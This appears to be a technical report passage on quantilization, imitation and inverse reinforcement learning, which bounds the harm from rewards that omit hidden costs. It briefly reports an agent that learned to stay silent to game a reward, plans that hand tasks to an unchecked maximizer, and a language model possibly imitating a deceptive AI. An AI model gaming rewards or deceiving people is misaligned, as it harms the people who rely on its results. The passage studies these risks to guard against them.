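Suppose that hidden benefits are unlimited but no action has a hidden loss greater than $c$. Optimization then guarantees $\max U - c$, since the agent takes the action with the highest stated reward and loses at most $c$. This holds even if the teacher almost never takes that action, or if the actions are continuous and the teacher takes it with probability zero. Imitation still guarantees $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$. These two bounds are Carey's Theorem 7. In the ten-action example they are $10 - c$ and 5, so optimization has the better bound when $c$ is below 5.

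Theorem 8 is meant to show that no strategy beats the better of these two, but the paper states it incorrectly. In the paper's version, for any strategy there is an allowed hidden reward under which the expected true reward is at most $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ *and* at most $\max U - c$. With $c = 2$, the optimizer would then get at most 5 under some hidden reward, although Theorem 7 guarantees it at least 8.

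Carey's proof supports a weaker claim, which is enough. Take $k \le c$, and let $\lambda$ be the lowest density ratio $S(a)/D(a)$ among the teacher's actions. Any strategy can then be split into two parts,

$$S \;=\; \lambda D + (1-\lambda)S',$$

where $S'$ never takes the actions with the lowest ratio. The agent in effect imitates with probability $\lambda$ and otherwise plays $S'$. The adversary sets the hidden reward to $-c$ on every action that $S'$ uses. On the actions that $S'$ avoids, it sets whatever value brings the teacher's average to exactly $-k$. The agent's expected true reward is then

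$$\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k\big) + (1-\lambda)\big(\mathbb{E}_{S'}[U] - c\big).$$

The first bracket is imitation's guarantee, and the second is at most $\max U - c$. A weighted average of two numbers can't exceed the larger one, but it can exceed the smaller one. The last line of the proof is wrong because it bounds the average by both. Carey's conclusion still holds, because one of the two extremes has the best guarantee.

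The adversary's plan needs $k \le c$, since otherwise it would have to go below the floor. If $k > c$, the designer learns nothing from the demonstrations, because the teacher's average hidden reward can't be below $-c$ anyway. Optimization is then best.

Quantilizing does badly here because the agent gives up stated reward to spread its risk, yet the adversary can impose a loss on every action it uses. When $c = 4$, for example, the adversary can impose a loss of 4 on each action of a quantilizer that picks among actions 8, 9 and 10. These losses total 12, and a hidden benefit of 1 on each of the other seven actions brings the net total to the permitted −5. The quantilizer gets $9 - 4 = 5$, while always taking action 10 guarantees 6. With $c = 6$, the quantilizer gets 3, the optimizer 4 and the imitator 5.

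### A floor and a ceiling together

A designer may be able to limit the hidden reward on both sides. Carey's paper doesn't solve this case. The solution here is original to this report and follows from the minimax theorem. Under that theorem, the best guarantee for a finite set of actions is the same whether the adversary chooses its hidden reward after seeing the agent's probabilities or has to commit to one first.

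So let the adversary commit first, as in the earlier levelling argument. It wants to hold the true reward of every action to some level $w$ or below. Within that aim, it should make each hidden reward as high as it can, because benefits raise the teacher's average and pay for losses elsewhere:

$$I(a) \;=\; \min\big(b,\; w - U(a)\big).$$

Two things stop it from lowering $w$ further. The action with the highest stated reward can lose at most $c$, so $w$ can't go below $\max U - c$. And the teacher's average must stay at or above $-k$, which means that $w$ can't go below $v + b$, where $v$ solves the same equation as before, $\mathbb{E}_D[(U-v)^+] = k + b$. The best guarantee is therefore

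$$\max\big\{\,\max U - c,\;\; v + b\,\big\}.$$

Optimization guarantees the first number. The quantilizer that keeps only the demonstrations scoring above $v$ guarantees the second, because its guarantee doesn't require a floor. The designer computes both and uses the strategy with the larger guarantee, and no mixture of the two does better.

Carey's cases all follow from this formula. Without a floor, only $v + b$ remains. As the ceiling rises, $v + b$ falls until it reaches imitation's $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ and stays there, which gives the choice between optimization and imitation in Theorems 7 and 8. With no limits, only imitation remains. The formula also covers $k \ge c$, where optimization wins or ties because $v + b$ is at most $\max U - k$.

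The table gives the best guarantee and strategy for the ten actions, again with $k = 0.5$.

| Ceiling | $c = 2$ | $c = 4$ | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b = 0$ | 8, optimization | 7.33, $q = 0.3$ | 7.33, $q = 0.3$ |
| $b = 2$ | 8, optimization | 6, optimization | 5.43, $q = 0.7$ |
| $b \ge 4$ or no ceiling | 8, optimization | 6, optimization | 5, imitation |

In the middle column, where $c = 4$, raising the ceiling from 0 to 2 changes the best strategy from quantilizing to optimizing, so more uncertainty oddly makes the agent bolder. Possible hidden benefits make the demonstrations less informative but leave the floor unchanged, so the designer relies on the floor instead of the teacher.

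Relying on the floor is dangerous because it may not exist. Suppose that $b = 2$ and the designer optimizes believing that $c = 2$, expecting at least 8. If there is no floor, action 10 can have a hidden loss of 23, and the guarantee is −13. A designer who makes the opposite mistake, by quantilizing with $q = 0.7$ when the floor does hold, gets a guarantee of 5.43 when 8 was possible. I would want very good evidence for a floor before building an agent that depended on it.

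### Limits that differ between actions

The limits on the hidden reward can differ between actions, and are tighter for actions that are well understood. The derivation still works with a separate ceiling $b(a)$ and floor $-c(a)$ for each action, but the two strategies then rank actions differently. The optimizer should choose the action with the highest value of $U(a) - c(a)$, the lowest its true reward could be. The quantilizer should rank the demonstrations by $U(a) + b(a)$, the highest their true reward could be, so that it drops only those that could not have been very good.

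This matters when a designer knows the scale of the true reward. Suppose that in the ten-action example the true reward must lie between 1 and 10, like the stated reward. The hidden reward can then lower the value of action 10 by up to 9 but can't raise it, and can raise the value of action 1 by up to 9 but can't lower it. Every action has the same best possible value, 10, so all the actions rank equally and the agent should imitate.

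The adversary can give all ten actions a true reward of 5, with hidden rewards that run from −5 on action 10 to +4 on action 1 and average −0.5. No strategy can then get more than 5, which imitation guarantees. The same construction works for any stated reward, as long as $\mathbb{E}_D[U] - k$ lies within the scale. Knowing the scale of the true reward and the teacher's average hidden reward therefore never justifies, alone, departing from the teacher.

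*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) obtains bounds for quantilization when the true reward is at most 1 per step, but under a different assumption about errors, namely that the observed reward is correct except in certain corrupt states. An agent that picks at random among states with high observed reward then does badly only to the extent that those states are corrupt. According to the paper, the strength of its bounds "heavily depends on the assumptions we are willing to make", such as how common high-reward states are.

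### A limit on correlation

There are also ways to limit the hidden reward without setting a ceiling or a floor on any single action. One is the correlation constraint of Liu and colleagues, in which a reference policy plays the part of the teacher. Besides the correlation $r$ between the stated and the true reward, they fix the true reward's average and standard deviation under that policy. For agents that stay within the reference policy's range of behavior, they prove that the true reward exceeds the reference policy's by at least

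$$r\,\mathbb{E}_S[\hat U] \;-\; \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(S\,\|\,D) - \mathbb{E}_S[\hat U]^2}\,.$$

Here the improvement is in standard deviations of the true reward. $\hat U$ is the stated reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under $D$. The quantity $\chi^2(S\,\|\,D)$ measures how far the agent departs from the teacher, and is the average over $D$ of $(S(a)/D(a) - 1)^2$. It is 0 when the agent imitates the teacher and 9 when the agent always takes action 10.

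For the ten actions, the bound guarantees these improvements over the teacher. The second strategy, a gradual one, takes action $a$ with probability $(a-1)/45$, so it never takes action 1 and takes action 10 a fifth of the time.

| Strategy | $r = 0.5$ | $r = 0.8$ | $r = 0.95$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gradual reweighting | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.61 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.3$ | −0.19 | 0.42 | 0.87 |
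| Always action 10 | −1.43 | −0.28 | 0.69 |

Changing the teacher's probabilities in proportion to $\hat U$ is now a safer way to improve on the teacher than the quantilizer's sharp cutoff. The correlation $r$ alone determines this agent's average true reward, so the adversary cannot lower it, and the agent does better than the teacher for any positive $r$. At high correlations, however, the quantilizer is worth its extra risk.

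This family is practical because the designer has to supply only $r$. The true reward's average and standard deviation are also fixed, but Liu and colleagues show that they shift and scale every policy's guarantee in the same way, so they don't affect which policy is best. By contrast, $k$, $b$ and $c$ are amounts of reward, so to set them a designer has to estimate how many points an unforeseen problem might be worth.

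### Which limits are realistic

In the forum post *When to use quantilization*, Carey argues that limits on both sides are generally unrealistic, because the actions of people or AI systems can bring astronomical benefits or harms. The same objection applies to a floor without a ceiling. For a fully general, autonomous task, Carey thinks the hidden reward should have no limits in either direction, since even demonstrated actions can have complex effects far into the future.

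On that view, only imitation is safe. Carey finds some consolation in projects that would imitate human reasoning, such as brain emulation and factored cognition, which splits a hard question into small pieces that people could answer. But Carey cautions that these methods could produce little more than a system that thinks faster than people, but no better.

MIRI reports a related finding by Taylor that quantilizers behave poorly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. If small choices have large effects in both directions, the harms and benefits may nearly cancel in the teacher's average. An agent that selects among those choices can keep the harms and lose the benefits. In the terms used here, $k$ is small but $b$ is very large, and the best $q$ is 1.

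The post is more hopeful about Taylor's own assumption, $I \le 0$, for some tasks. Carey lists what would have to be true:

- It is enough for the agent to do somewhat better than a human demonstrator.
- The designer and teacher have between them conveyed everything important, either in the reward function or in the demonstrations.
- The agent does not make astronomical, unseen benefits less frequent than they were under the teacher.
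- For quantilizing to beat imitation, the stated reward must also vary enough between actions to make a departure from the teacher worthwhile.

The third condition seems to me the hardest to check, because it concerns benefits that nobody has noticed. Lost benefits are often easy to notice afterwards, and the designer can correct the reward function for those that people know about and can restore. For example, if the counters are dirty, the designer can stop the robot, add points for wiping them and start again. But this changes the problem, since the guarantee is for an agent that acts once, with no one correcting the reward function along the way.

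A comment under Carey's post raises the case of schoolteachers paid by their students' test scores. A reply recasts it as a hiring problem, in which a school could quantilize by picking at random from the teachers whose scores pass some threshold. The reply warns that if all the teachers exploit the tests as far as they can, nothing limits how much of their measured performance is counterfeit. A ceiling of $b = 0$ would also be a poor assumption, even if nobody cheated, because tests leave out much of what good teachers do, and a teacher who spends time on those things may score lower as a result.

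The assumption fits better when the stated reward counts everything good about the task and omits only side effects. In one of Carey's test tasks, based on a pinball game, the true reward is the score minus a penalty for trapping the ball between two bumpers. The hidden reward can't be positive here because the designer wants only a high score obtained without trapping the ball.

A floor is most plausible when something outside the reward function limits the damage. A boat that goes in circles in a simulated race wastes computing time and loses the race, and a designer can quantify that damage. A floor is harder to justify for a trading program. Its account balance may limit how much money it can lose, but the stated reward already includes those losses. If the program sets off a market crash, most of the harm falls on other people, and the account balance doesn't limit that harm.

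## What the demonstrations are assumed to show, and how one could check it

To use a quantilizer, a designer needs a number for $k$, the limit on the teacher's average hidden loss. In *When to use quantilization*, Carey justifies this limit by arguing that teachers should not leave their own frequent mistakes out of the reward function.

Suppose that the designer forgot several kinds of failure, and that the teacher commits failure $j$ with probability $p_j$ at a cost of $\ell_j$. If there are no hidden benefits, the demonstrations are $k$-adequate when

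$$\sum_j p_j\,\ell_j \;\le\; k ,$$

where the sum covers only the failures missing from $U$. A person teaching the household robot may drop half the mugs without raising $k$, because the designer already subtracts points for broken mugs. If the same person often splashes water on the floor and the reward function omits this, the splashes do count. A forgotten failure that the teacher never commits adds nothing.

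The teacher therefore doesn't have to be skilled, rational, consistent or close to optimal, although some other methods of learning from demonstrations require this. In the ten-action example, the teacher ignores the scores and picks at random. A clumsy teacher gives the agent less behavior worth copying, but $k$ rises only if the clumsiness causes harm that the designer forgot to count.

The condition limits only an average, so it also allows rare disasters, such as a loss of 500,000 on one run in a million when $k = 0.5$.

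The formalism also assumes that an action has the same hidden reward whoever takes it. This assumption can fail when an agent works on a different scale from its teacher. One person who writes and runs a small trading program may do no harm, but thousands of copies of an agent doing the same might.

A designer can lower $k$ by watching the teacher and adding the failures they see to the reward function. This moves a loss from $I$ to $U$ and leaves the true reward unchanged. Suppose that in the ten-action example, with $k = 0.5$, the designer finds that action 10 has a hidden loss of 3. Its stated reward drops to 7. The teacher takes action 10 a tenth of the time, so $k$ drops by 0.3 to 0.2. The best strategy is now to pick at random between actions 8 and 9, which guarantees $8.5 - 0.2/0.2 = 7.5$ instead of 7.33, while imitating the teacher still guarantees 5.

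### Why a sample can't establish k

Nothing records hidden losses automatically, so to estimate $k$, someone has to examine demonstrations and judge what losses the reward function missed. We assume that expert reviewers can do this perfectly, but too slowly to score everything the agent does.

Even perfect reviewers can miss most of the danger. If one demonstration in a million ends in a disaster with a loss of one million, and nothing else goes wrong, the teacher's average loss is 1. Reviewers who examine ten thousand of these demonstrations have a 99 percent chance of finding no disaster, in which case their estimate of $k$ will be zero. But if the disastrous action has a high stated reward, a 0.01-quantilizer can take it a hundred times as often as the teacher, or once in ten thousand runs, which gives an expected loss of 100.

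*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) uses the same construction to show that no sample can give an upper bound on the average of a non-negative quantity with no known maximum. An event with probability $\tau$ and size $v/\tau$ adds $v$ to the average. However large $v$ is, one can make $\tau$ small enough that the sample will probably miss the event.

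A more sophisticated statistical test doesn't help. Suppose a test uses $n$ reviewed demonstrations to certify that a teacher's average loss is at most $k$, and it must wrongly certify a teacher at most 5 percent of the time, whatever the pattern of losses. For any teacher who meets the standard, there could be a second who behaves identically except that, with a tiny probability $\varepsilon$ in each demonstration, they cause a loss large enough to push their average above $k$. With probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which is close to 1, the second teacher's sample contains no such loss and looks just like the first teacher's. Since the test can certify the second teacher at most 5 percent of the time, it can certify the first only slightly more often, which is no real improvement on ignoring the demonstrations and certifying one teacher in twenty at random.

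This argument goes back to Bahadur and Savage (1956), in *The nonexistence of certain statistical procedures in nonparametric problems*. It doesn't rule out testing in the other direction. When losses can't be negative, a designer can use a sample to show that $k$ is too low. Zhu and Duchi (2026), in *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests*, prove that the following number is a valid p-value for the claim that the average loss is at most $k$:

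$$p \;=\; \min_{0\le t\le 1}\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1 + t\,(L_i/k - 1)} .$$

Here $L_i$ is the loss in demonstration $i$. If the claim is true, $p$ falls below 0.05 at most 5 percent of the time. A gambler who doubts the claim could bet a fraction $t$ of their money against it on every demonstration. Each bet would multiply their money by $1 - t + tL_i/k$, so they couldn't expect to profit if the claim is true. The p-value is one divided by the gambler's final wealth if they start with 1 and bet the fraction that turns out best in hindsight.

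Suppose the designer claims that $k = 0.5$, and the reviewers find one loss of 300 in a hundred demonstrations. The sample average is 3, six times the claimed limit, but $p$ is 0.38, so this could easily be bad luck. If they find two such losses, $p$ falls to 0.043 and the designer should give up the claim.

Even this one-sided check fails if hidden benefits are also unlimited, because unseen benefits could offset any losses the reviewers find. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that no method valid for every distribution can give a finite confidence interval for the average of a quantity with no limit in either direction. If the hidden reward has a ceiling $b$, the designer can make the check work again by applying it to the shortfall $b - I$ with the limit $k + b$.

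### What a limit on the losses would add

To certify $k$, a designer has to assume something about how bad the losses can be, most simply a largest possible loss $c$. If reviewers find no loss in $n$ demonstrations, the designer can be 95 percent confident that the rate of losses is below about $3/n$, and therefore that $k$ is below $3c/n$. In the disaster example, where $c$ is one million, ten thousand demonstrations without a loss show only that $k$ is below 300. Lowering that limit to 1 would take about three million.

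The reviewers can do less work, because the designer needs to know the agent's loss, not the teacher's. Ten thousand clean demonstrations limit a 0.01-quantilizer's expected loss to $0.0003c/0.01 = 0.03c$, but the quantilizer copies only about a hundred of them. If the designer fixes the cutoff score in advance and the reviewers examine only the hundred or so demonstrations above it, a clean result again limits the expected loss to about $0.03c$, with a hundredth of the work.

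A weaker assumption limits the average of some power of the loss, such as its square. *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation* (2022) notes that without a known limit of this kind, estimating an average is provably impossible. If the average squared loss is at most $M$ and a share $p$ of demonstrations involve any loss, the average loss is at most $\sqrt{pM}$. In the disaster example, $M$ is one million, so ten thousand clean demonstrations would limit $k$ to about 17. But $M$ is the average of a quantity that has no limit, so the designer can't establish it from the sample either.

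These calculations assume that reviewers have found no failures. Reviewers who have already found some kinds of failure may want to know how common the kinds they haven't found could be. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) proves that if the number of kinds is unlimited, the sample size alone gives no useful limit on the probability of the most common unseen kind. With enough kinds, even some fairly common ones will be missing from the sample by chance.

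### Where the demonstration distribution comes from

The guarantees refer to $D$, the teacher's true probabilities, but a designer has only a record of what the teacher did. Carey adds that a trained quantilizer only approximates the distribution it should sample from.

A limited record does not worsen the bound on average loss if the agent only replays runs from it. If the agent picks at random among the hundred highest-scoring of ten thousand recorded runs, its expected loss is at most the total loss in the record divided by a hundred. Averaged over all the records the teacher might have produced, this bound is $10{,}000k/100$, or $k/q$ as before. But the risk is spread very unevenly across records. In the disaster example, 99 percent of records are clean and the agent is safe. In the other 1 percent, the disaster may be among the hundred runs. If it is, the agent repeats it one time in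 a hundred, for an expected loss of about 10,000.

A robot in a kitchen it has never seen can't replay a recording, so it needs a model that predicts what the teacher would do there. The quantilizer then samples from the model's distribution $\hat D$ instead of $D$. If $\hat D(a)$ is at most $m$ times $D(a)$ for every action $a$, the expected loss is at most $mk/q$. The designer therefore needs a model that never overestimates an action's probability by a large factor.

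Ordinary training doesn't ensure this. It penalizes a model heavily for giving a low probability to something the teacher does, but hardly at all for giving a small probability to something the teacher never does. Suppose the teacher never takes the action with the highest stated reward, but the model gives it a probability of 0.001. A 0.01-quantilizer takes this action a tenth of the time, and a 0.001-quantilizer takes it every time. Since the teacher never takes it, $k$ doesn't limit the action's hidden loss.

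*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem for agents that maximize reward while staying close to an imitator. It measures closeness by KL divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the agent's probabilities and the imitator's. The agent can do things the teacher never would, even when the agent's behavior and the teacher's are both very close to the imitator's predictions.

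They also prove that an ideal imitator has this problem. It considers every program that could produce the teacher's behavior and gives shorter programs more weight. For each such program, a slightly longer one behaves identically until some unprecedented event, then starts maximizing the stated reward. Data from before the event can't distinguish the two. If the second program is $\Delta$ bits longer, the imitator must keep at least about a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of its weight on maximizing, however well the teacher behaved. More data helps only as the simple unprecedented events occur, which makes $\Delta$ grow extremely slowly.

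A quantilizer with a moderate $q$ is less exposed to this than an agent with a loose KL limit. With $q = 0.01$, it can multiply the probability of a plan by at most 100, so a $\Delta$ of 20 bits would leave the chance of maximizing at about one in ten thousand. Cohen and colleagues ran experiments with limits of 10 and 20 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Their agent played a teacher and earned reward when a simulated student's replies sounded positive. With the 20-nat limit, it learned to say nothing, because the student's replies were then empty and earned a middling score. With the 10-nat limit, it did so only some of the time. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations behind the language model had a teacher who kept silent, so the model probably assigned this behavior too high a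 probability.

The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible hypothesis about the teacher assigns to it. If the true hypothesis is among them, the imitator's probability for an action never exceeds the teacher's, so an agent that takes each action at most $1/q$ times as often as the imitator predicts again has a hidden loss of at most $k/q$. The imitator's probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that it asks a person for help. This probability shrinks toward zero over time, but the proof allows it to shrink as slowly as $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ steps, in which case the requests never stop. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator.

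In an online discussion of Taylor's and Carey's work, a reader raised a different difficulty by asking what $D$ would be if a model could predict a person's action almost with certainty. Such a model would put nearly all its probability on one action, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. With a less accurate model, the spread of actions would depend more on the model's flaws than on the person.

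The reply was that people often fail to follow a plan because it didn't occur to them, not because they judged it bad. One could therefore let $D$ be the range of actions predicted under varied starting conditions. For example, one could reorder a list of options, make the room slightly warmer or put random words in the person's mind. This can make some decisions worse, such as whether to wear a jacket. Also, $k$ then describes a person in conditions that nobody has observed, so reviewing real demonstrations provides less evidence about $k$.

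Another way to get a wide range of actions is to use a language model trained on many people's writing. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests asking such a model how a good person would accomplish the task, sampling several answers and keeping the best. The more answers one samples, the less typical the best one is. The model could be imitating an unusually capable biologist, or a deceptive AI posing as one. A commenter replies that this statistical tradeoff probably matters less than whether the training data was safe.

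### Harmful actions that are already in the demonstrations

MIRI stresses that a quantilizer's results depend strongly on how one specifies $D$. If $D$ comes from human programmers, plans that hand the task to a maximizer may not be rare, since programmers often write code that searches for the best solution. Such plans may also be common if $D$ is a broad distribution that favors simple plans, because "build something that maximizes the score" is a simple plan.

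Suppose that one plan in a thousand sets up another optimizer, and that these plans have the highest stated rewards and a hidden loss of 10,000 each. A 0.01-quantilizer chooses one of them a tenth of the time, so its expected loss is 1,000. The guarantee still holds, but the true $k$ is at least 10. With stated rewards between 1 and 10, a designer who knew this would imitate the demonstrations, while one who assumed a $k$ of 0.5 and used $q = 0.3$ would get an expected loss of about 33.

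A similar problem arises when the teachers themselves game the measure. If 2 percent of schoolteachers drill their classes for the test and get the highest scores, a school that hires at random from the top 10 percent will hire one of them a fifth of the time, and a school that hires from the top 2 percent will always hire one of them.

The share who do this depends partly on what they gain from a high score. The commenter who raised the schoolteacher example under *When to use quantilization* suggests paying teachers for passing a threshold instead of for every extra point. Good teachers who care about real learning could then expect to pass without drilling, though weak teachers would still have a reason to drill. A designer could also collect the demonstrations before the teachers know the scoring rule. They might still contain mistakes that the reward function does not penalize, but the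 teachers would have had no reason to choose mistakes that score well.

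## When the teacher is assumed to act almost optimally

A quantilizer's guarantee holds even for a clumsy teacher, as long as the losses missing from the reward function are small on average. Inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers a reward function from someone's behavior, usually assumes instead that the teacher is good at the task. In a mild form of this assumption, the teacher's average true reward is within some amount $\varepsilon$ of the best available:

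$$\mathbb{E}_D[V] \;\ge\; \max_a V(a) - \varepsilon .$$

Suppose we replace $k$-adequacy with the assumption that the teacher acts almost optimally, and otherwise let the hidden reward be any function. Subtracting 1,000 from the value of every action lowers the true reward but leaves the teacher exactly as close to optimal, so no strategy can guarantee any particular amount of true reward. We can still compare a strategy with imitation.

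### Why imitation is hard to beat in the same task

No strategy can average more than the best action is worth, so for every $S$,

$$\mathbb{E}_S[V] \;\le\; \max_a V(a) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_D[V] + \varepsilon .$$

An agent can therefore beat its teacher by at most $\varepsilon$. Let $G(a) = \max V - V(a)$ be the regret of an action, the amount by which it falls short of the best. Regret is never negative, and its average over the demonstrations is at most $\varepsilon$. These are the conditions on the hidden loss in Taylor's problem, with $\varepsilon$ in place of $k$, so the agent's average regret can reach $r\varepsilon$, where $r$ is its highest density ratio. The teacher's average regret is then $\varepsilon$, so the agent does worse than the teacher by $(r-1)\varepsilon$. As before, the agent can do worse by any amount if it takes an action that the teacher never takes.

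For the ten actions, with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the possible differences from the teacher are:

| Strategy | Most it can gain | Most it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 0 | 0 |
| Quantilizer, $q = 0.3$ | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Always action 10 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Always an action the teacher never takes | 0.5 | no limit |

The stated reward has no effect on these numbers. The hidden reward may be any function, so the true reward may also be any function, whatever the stated reward is.

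The example also shows that near-optimality is a strong assumption. When the hidden reward could only lower the total and $k$ was 0.5, quantilizing improved on imitation's guarantee by 2.33. Under those limits, the teacher's average true reward is always at least 2.33 below the best possible, so also assuming $\varepsilon = 0.5$ would be a contradiction. A teacher who chooses evenly among actions scored from 1 to 10 can be nearly optimal only if the hidden reward cancels most of the differences in score.

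An agent can outperform its teacher only to the extent that the teacher is suboptimal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites a 2007 result by Syed and Schapire as showing that a learned policy might outperform the human's, which is consistent with this limit. But if the teacher is nearly optimal, a designer has little reason to do anything except copy the teacher. The assumption becomes useful in a new task, where the agent has no demonstrations to copy but the hidden reward may be the same.

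### One hidden reward across many tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies an agent that does one task after another for the same person. Each task has its own stated reward $U_t$, which the agent knows. The true reward is $U_t + I$, where $I$ is a hidden reward that is the same for every task. In the paper's example of a self-driving car, $U_t$ might reward the car for parallel parking, while $I$ covers courtesy to pedestrians and other drivers. A car that knew only $U_t$ might park successfully but box in the neighboring vehicles.

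The rewards here belong to states of the world, and $I$ gives each state a number between −1 and 1. Adding the same amount to every state wouldn't change anyone's behavior, so Amin and colleagues set the hidden reward of one reference state to zero, which leaves $d$ numbers to learn. A policy's value is its average true reward per step, with earlier steps counting more. In each task:

1. The agent sees the stated reward and how the world responds to actions, and proposes a policy.
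2. The person accepts the policy if its value is within a tolerance $\eta$ of the best possible.
3. Otherwise the person is surprised and demonstrates an optimal policy.

The person only has to judge whether a proposal is good enough, not estimate how bad it is. The agent tries to keep the total number of surprises small.

If the agent may design the tasks, it can learn every number in $I$ to within $\eta$ from about $\log_2(1/\eta)$ demonstrations. It sets up a world where, from each state, the person can either stay there forever or move to the reference state and remain there. The person prefers to stay in state $s$ when $U_t(s) + I(s)$ is positive, so setting $U_t(s) = -0.5$ reveals whether $I(s)$ is above 0.5. Each demonstration covers all the states at once and halves the range of possible values for each. Seven demonstrations are enough to learn every value to within 0.01, however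 many states there are.

Few real agents could rearrange the world like this. The method also needs an exactly optimal teacher, because a teacher who is close to optimal on average can still be far from optimal in a single state. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely starting states and the teacher is within 0.001 of optimal on average. In one state with a hidden reward of 1, the teacher could wrongly leave when the agent first asks whether $I(s)$ is positive. The agent would then never consider a positive value for that state again.

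If someone else picks the tasks, the agent may never learn $I$, since it could face the same task forever. It can still limit the number of surprises. Amin and colleagues have the agent keep track of an ellipsoid, a stretched ball in $d$ dimensions, which contains every hidden reward that is still possible. The agent plans as if the hidden reward at the center, $c$, were the real one. Let $x$ list the share of discounted time that the agent's policy spends in each state, and let $x^*$ do the same for the person's policy. After a surprise, the agent knows that the person's policy is better by more than $\eta$:

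$$(U_t + I)\cdot(x^* - x) \;>\; \eta .$$

But the agent had chosen the best policy for $c$, so

$$(U_t + c)\cdot(x^* - x) \;\le\; 0 .$$

Subtracting removes the stated reward and leaves

$$(I - c)\cdot(x^* - x) \;>\; \eta .$$

The real hidden reward therefore lies on one side of a plane through the center, and the agent can discard the other half of the ellipsoid. It draws the smallest ellipsoid around what remains, which has at most $e^{-1/(2(d+1))}$ times the old volume. For $d = 10$, each surprise shrinks the volume by at least 4.4 percent. This can't go on forever, because the agent never discards a hidden reward that is within $\eta/2$ of the real one in every state. The total number of surprises is at most

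$$2d(d+1)\,\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\eta} .$$

With $d = 10$ and $\eta = 0.1$, this is about 1,065. Some surprises are unavoidable. Amin and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm, an adversary can choose tasks that cause a number of surprises proportional to $d\log(1/\eta)$. The adversary asks about one state at a time and sets the stated reward so that, given what the agent has learned, either answer is equally likely to be right.

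The bound doesn't limit when the surprises happen, so one could come after thousands of successful tasks. If the person checks each policy before the agent acts, a surprise only takes up some of their time, but if they check afterwards, the harm has already happened.

This argument, unlike the one for tasks that the agent designs, also works for a nearly optimal teacher. If each demonstration is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and $\varepsilon$ is less than $\eta$, the teacher's policy still beats the agent's by more than $\eta - \varepsilon$, so the same bound holds with $\eta - \varepsilon$ in place of $\eta$. In the example, setting $\varepsilon = 0.05$ raises the limit from about 1,065 surprises to about 1,217.

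People usually demonstrate a single run rather than a complete policy, so Amin and colleagues have the person start from the state where the agent went wrong, since a run from the usual starting point might never reach it. The agent collects a batch of these corrections before discarding any candidate hidden rewards, and the bound grows by a factor of roughly $1/\eta^2$.

### Planning for every reward that fits the demonstrations

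Many designers have demonstrations of only one task, and many different rewards can explain the same behavior. A person who carries mugs around a rug may be protecting the rug, or may like walking past the window. A reward of zero everywhere fits any demonstration, since it makes every policy optimal. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that under the standard models of a teacher, behavior in one environment isn't enough to guarantee the right optimal policies in another where actions have different effects, even if the model of the teacher is exactly right.

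The feasible set is the set of rewards that fit the demonstrations. According to *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025), some methods pick an arbitrary member of this set and plan for it, while others minimize the average shortfall under a prior distribution. A more cautious designer can plan for the worst member.

Zhou and Li (2023), in *PAGAR*, take this approach. (The name stands for Protagonist Antagonist Guided Adversarial Reward.) The designer chooses a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and keeps the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all rewards under which the demonstrations are within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy. The agent then looks for the policy $\pi$ whose largest regret over this set is as small as possible:

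$$\min_{\pi}\;\max_{R\in\mathcal{R}}\;\Big[\max_{\pi'} J_R(\pi') - J_R(\pi)\Big],$$

where $J_R(\pi)$ is the expected total of reward $R$ under policy $\pi$. In practice, the program trains two policies and a reward function in turn. The antagonist policy tries to do as well as possible under the current reward, and the protagonist tries to keep up. The reward then changes to widen the gap between them, with a penalty if the demonstrations stop being nearly optimal.

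In a small example, the agent must reach each of two places within five steps with a probability of at least one half. The candidate rewards are weighted mixtures of a reward for visiting the first place and a reward for visiting the second. The mixture that best fits the demonstrations puts all its weight on the first place, and the best policy for that mixture reaches the second less than a quarter of the time. With a loose enough tolerance, PAGAR trains a policy that divides its visits between the two places and meets both requirements.

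*Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhou and Li, 2024) gives conditions that guarantee the agent does the task acceptably. Roughly, the set of candidate rewards must contain an aligned reward, and some policy must have low regret under every candidate. The paper calls a reward aligned if every acceptable policy scores higher under it than every unacceptable one.

In a simplified version of the argument, let $g$ be the gap between the best policy and the best unacceptable one under an aligned reward. If the agent's largest regret is below $g$, it outscores every unacceptable policy, so its policy is acceptable. In the demonstrated task, the teacher's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ under every candidate, so the agent can also keep its largest regret to at most $\varepsilon$, which is enough if $\varepsilon < g$. Exact imitation would then be acceptable for the same reason, so PAGAR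 can offer more than imitation only when demonstrations are too scarce to copy reliably or when the agent has to work in a new environment.

Zhou and Li tested both situations in mazes where the agent could see only a small area in front of it. With either ten demonstrations or one, PAGAR learned good policies with less practice than the standard imitation methods it was built on. It also outperformed them when the demonstrations came from one maze and the agent had to learn to navigate mazes with different layouts. On simulated robots, adding PAGAR to an existing method raised the score from 80.8 to 92.9 for one robot and left it at 108.4 for another.

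These results are good evidence that PAGAR helps when demonstrations are scarce, but they don't test the guarantee, because neural networks only approximate the best policies and the worst reward. The designer also has to choose the tolerance, which Zhou and Li suggest adjusting according to how well the agent learns.

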